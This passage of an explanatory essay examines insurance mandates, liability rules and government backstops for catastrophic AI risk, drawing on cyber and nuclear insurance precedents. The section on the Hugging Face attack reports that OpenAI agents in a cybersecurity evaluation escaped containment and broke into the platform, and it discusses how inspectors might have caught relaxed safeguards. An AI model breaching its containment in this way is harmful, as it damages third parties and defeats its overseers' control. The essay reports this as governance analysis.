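Trout sketches one insurance mandate that would achieve little and another that might work. The weaker one would require many AI companies, including those that only deploy other companies' models, to carry a modest amount of cover, about $100 million, against many kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for the new business and learn about the risk only as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if they legally could. The largest companies would use captives, which are insurers that they own and that insure only them. Because a captive pays claims from its parent's wealth, no outsider would gain a reason to check on the company.

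Trout prefers a mandate that would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating, and could not use a captive insurer, meaning one it owns.

Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell this cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of cover to cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, it could force insurance companies to share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Either body would probably have a monopoly, which Trout considers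 an advantage because no competing insurer could benefit from its safety research.

In the $300 billion example, $2 billion of cover barely reduces the developer's inability to pay. If the insurer can see the safety team's work, the cover raises the team's value to the developer from $30 million to about $32 million. Trout accepts that insurance cannot add much to what the richest companies can pay. The case for the narrow mandate rests on the industry's other problems, such as the race for market share and overconfident founders, which an insurer might counter by insisting on precautions.

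The insurer might not insist on enough precaution. With $2 billion at stake, it would save only $2 million a year in expected claims if the developer hired the $50 million team. Trout replies that insurers work harder to prevent a loss that could ruin them, as $2 billion might ruin a specialised insurer. That seems plausible, but Shavell's model does not account for it.

The surcharge for opacity that Weil describes might give developers more reason to accept inspection than to take more care. If insurers did sell $2 billion of cover at 6% to 10%, the developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year. The fair premium at a 1% risk is $20 million, so most of the price would be a charge for uncertainty. If opening itself to inspection halved that charge, the developer would save $50 million to $90 million a year, whereas hiring the safety team would reduce the fair premium by only $2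 million.

Trout also cites field evidence that pollution insurance tends to reduce catastrophic accidents such as oil spills and leaking waste tanks, while insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes increases that pollution. This pattern would favour the narrow mandate. But two of the four works cited on catastrophic accidents are by Yin and colleagues, who had no uninsured petrol stations for comparison.

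### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, think regulators already tried a similar approach with cyber insurance and failed. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would find out which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

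The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers did little to improve security. They rely mainly on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, even if it forgot to switch it on for some old accounts. Finding such gaps takes expensive technical tests. Most insurers therefore base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays the same as before.

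Insurers also had poor data. Many victims didn't disclose cyberattacks, and attackers changed their methods whenever defences improved. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry. Insurers sometimes avoid investigating an incident closely because people suing their customer might obtain the report.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find AI even harder to supervise, because the technology changes quickly, experts disagree about how to secure it, and one flaw in a popular model could harm a large share of an insurer's customers at once. They prefer laws that require developers to report harms and carry out audits and tests.

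Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. They think fears about the insurability of AI are exaggerated, because cyber insurance also began small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But that growth doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that the market grew without making its customers safer.

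Trout concedes that insurers may be unable to tell one developer's safeguards from another's, but argues that they have other tools. An insurer can refuse cover until a company adopts a particular precaution, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium based on size makes a dangerous activity more expensive, which could slow competing companies that deploy models too fast. Trout adds that a government agency would find the risk just as hard to judge.

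The small number of frontier developers is a better reason to expect a different result. A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers cannot afford to test each one's network, but an insurer with five customers and billions at stake could keep engineers at every one. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million already get far more attention than smaller ones.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers replace questionnaires with performance tests, much as security firms try to break into a client's network. They report that insurers are not close to doing this yet. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.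 The length of task that an AI agent can finish alone also doubles about every four months, or about three times during a one-year policy.

### Nuclear insurers and a mutual for AI

Trout's best example of an insurer that can observe its customers' precautions comes from nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to carry insurance, and insurance companies pooled their money to form American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and adjusts each reactor's premium based on what its inspectors find. These adjustments match up with the government regulator's reports and a private industry safety index.

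The insurers also estimated the overall risk well. Their 1981 premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, whereas a government report had estimated one in 20,000. A later study of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

Nuclear insurance is strong evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with very little loss data, but weaker evidence that they prevent disasters, since the government also regulates the reactors. Nuclear insurers have also stayed cautious, and the most cover they offer has barely risen since 1957 after inflation. Reactors change slowly, so what an inspector learns this year will mostly hold next year, which is much less true of what an inspector learns about an AI developer.

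Insurers do worse with risks they have not thought of. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that day caused $32.5 billion in insured losses. Trout points out that governments and markets had not foreseen such an attack either.

The owners of nuclear plants later formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which mainly covers damage to their own property. Trout thinks an AI mutual could similarly borrow engineers from its members, who understand the technology better than any outside insurer. In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed such a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026). It would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool their safety research. They complain that courts are slow and that most lawsuits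 end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

A mutual would preserve slightly more of a developer's incentive to take care than an ordinary insurer would. Suppose five equal developers own a mutual that covers a $10 billion accident in full. The developer that causes the accident bears a fifth of the cost as an owner. The safety team is therefore worth $2 million to a developer even if nobody sees the team's work, compared with nothing under an ordinary policy. Inspections and pressure from the other four would have to supply the remaining $8 million of the incentive.

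The other four would have good reason to apply that pressure, but they are also competitors. A developer might hesitate to show them how it secures its models, and they might all prefer modest standards. Trout sees the same danger of low standards with any monopoly insurer under a negligence rule. Courts often judge negligence by what is normal in the industry, so the insurer can limit claims by keeping industry standards low. Trout would therefore combine the mandate with strict liability.

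Several advocates of these plans would gain from them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that the research came before the job and that the company did not fund it. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the company, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has invested in it, according to Goldman (2025) in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has authors from the company, the insurers QBE and Generali, the insurance broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as academics, including the law professor Weil. Faure's warning that insurers have a motive to lobby for mandates applies here, though this does not make the advocates' arguments wrong.

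### Geistfeld on the cost of strict liability

Many legal scholars favour strict liability for AI because it is hard to prove that an opaque system was defective or its maker negligent. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would make people pay for the same insurance twice. This objection does not depend on whether insurers can see developers' precautions.

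Suppose an AI product injures someone whose health insurer pays $100,000 in medical bills. If the developer is liable, its insurer also pays for an injury the victim's policy already covered. Customers pay for both policies, once in their health premiums and again in the price of the product. Strict liability may still prevent some accidents, but Geistfeld argues that the people it is supposed to protect will be worse off if the extra insurance costs them more than the added safety is worth.

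The objection carries weight because Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and American courts often follow the institute's recommendations. It applies most clearly to ordinary injuries among a product's users. It seems weaker for a catastrophe that mainly harms strangers, who did not pay for the developer's insurance through the product's price. Trout also notes that existing policies leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks, so the developer's insurance would duplicate less cover. Strict liability limited to the disasters in Trout's narrow mandate might therefore avoid most of Geistfeld's criticism.

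### The attack on Hugging Face as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Weil thinks the incident revealed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. An inspector could have examined both beforehand by asking which safeguards OpenAI relaxed for the evaluation, testing whether the agents could get out, and checking who was watching them. A questionnaire would probably have missed the problem, because a developer that believes its tests are isolated would report that they are.

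The events that would lead Weil's insurers to reassess a policy might have come too late. One such event is the discovery of new capabilities, but developers run evaluations to discover capabilities, and this attack happened during one. An insurer would have had to approve the containment before the evaluation began.

After the attack, an insurer could have acted much faster than a court. It could have raised the premium or threatened to cancel the policy unless OpenAI fixed the problem, while California's case may take years. But OpenAI could presumably have paid for the damage itself, and insurance weakens care the most when the developer could have paid and the insurer cannot observe its precautions. If the policy had covered only losses above OpenAI's own assets, OpenAI would have had to pay for the damage, and the insurer would still have had good reason to treat the break-in as a warning.

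The lawsuit also illustrates Schwarcz and Wolff's point about incident reports. An insurer that investigated the attack thoroughly could have produced evidence for California to use against the insurer's own customer. If California proves that the attack was foreseeable, that will make it more plausible that a competent inspector could have foreseen it, although weaknesses are easier to see afterwards.

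### The market and the law at the end of 2026

Insurers are mostly moving away from covering AI. *The Information* reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Most existing policies don't mention AI and probably cover AI-related damage, but this could change as businesses renew them.

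CSIS thinks the most fundamental problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist. A few specialist insurers sell policies that name AI explicitly. Underwriters at Beazley, one of these insurers, ask detailed questions about AI governance before offering cover. These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

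The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but developers also struggle to buy enough cover. CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover, which is 1.5% of the $20 billion in the example. That much cover would raise the value of the example's safety team by at most $300,000 a year. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion settlement at least partly from its own funds, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for future claims, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

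Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think that insurers could offer businesses billions in cover for AI agents by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards. Their forecast excludes the catastrophes in Trout's narrow mandate. They write that covering those will take purpose-built institutions, which could include a mutual for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

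No American law appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm, and the main bill in Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would not require it either. The bill, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. Weil says an amendment could replace the auditors with insurers. CSIS would keep the auditors and let insurers use their findings, which would give insurers better information but would not remove the conflict of interest that worries Weil.

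Illinois has gone further than Congress. A law signed in July will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An insurer could read these summaries for free, but they will cover compliance with the law and may include little about whether a developer's containment works.

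CSIS describes the federal government's approach under President Trump as "light-touch", meaning that regulation should not unduly burden AI companies. The administration has made exceptions, such as using export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. An insurance mandate would clearly burden AI companies, but its supporters could present it as a way to avoid detailed federal safety rules.

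Liability rules matter as much as any insurance mandate, because an insurer prices only what its customer might have to pay. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have made some developers liable for harm. A year later he signed S.B. 53, a transparency law. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that this law limits the penalties for breaking it and does not focus on liability. If developers are rarely liable, compulsory insurance will be cheap and will have little effect on how careful they are.

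### Losses beyond private cover

In the $300 billion example, the developer and its insurer could pay about $50 billion between them. Friedman's shared residual liability would make the other frontier developers pay some of the rest. In a Lawfare article, Friedman models the scheme on state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims owed by a failed insurer. Price-Anderson similarly charges the operators of all licensed reactors after an accident at any one of them.

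Suppose five uninsured developers each have $30 billion. If one causes the $300 billion disaster, it pays $30 billion and the other four pay a combined $120 billion, so victims collect half of what they are owed. The safety team is still worth only $30 million to the developer that needs it, but it is now worth a combined $120 million to the other four. None of them would pay $50 million for it alone, but together they would gain by paying for the team or pressing the developer to hire it.

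Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that developers would have a reason to share their safety tools, since each would be paying for the others' failures. This could help with the underfunded research that worries Trout. A serious drawback is that one careless company could bankrupt four careful ones. The four would also need to know how careful the fifth was, so competitors would have to judge care instead of insurers. They have more expertise than insurers but perhaps less access.

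Weil would also have courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the disaster that almost happened. The developer has only $30 billion, so it could not pay $270 billion of the damages from a $300 billion disaster. If there were ten near misses for every such disaster, it would have to pay about $27 billion for each near miss to make up the shortfall. That is nearly everything it has, and a court might well hesitate to impose such a penalty when little harm was done.

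A government backstop could pay victims what private companies cannot. After the 2001 terrorist attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the cost of extreme terrorist losses up to a cap of $100 billion a year. Weil says Congress could choose a different cap for AI. CSIS recommends preparing a layered backstop modelled on Price-Anderson.

A free backstop gives the developer no more reason to take care. In a disaster, the developer still loses its $30 billion, and taxpayers compensate the victims. Trout warns that a badly designed backstop could make things worse. This would happen if it also paid for harm the developer could have covered itself.

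The government could instead charge for the protection. With $20 billion of private insurance, the developer in the example would leave $250 billion for the government to cover, at a fair price of $2.5 billion a year. If the insurer and the government both lowered their prices when the developer hired the safety team, the team would be worth nearly $300 million to the developer, close to its full value to society.

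For that to work, the government would have to observe the precautions that insurers struggle to observe, and roughly estimate the risk. The fair charge would be $250 million at a 0.1% annual risk and $12.5 billion at 5%. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests adapting the terrorism insurance law to measure AI risks as well as manage them. CSIS would start with a federal database of AI incidents, which it considers the cheapest of its recommendations and the one the others depend on.
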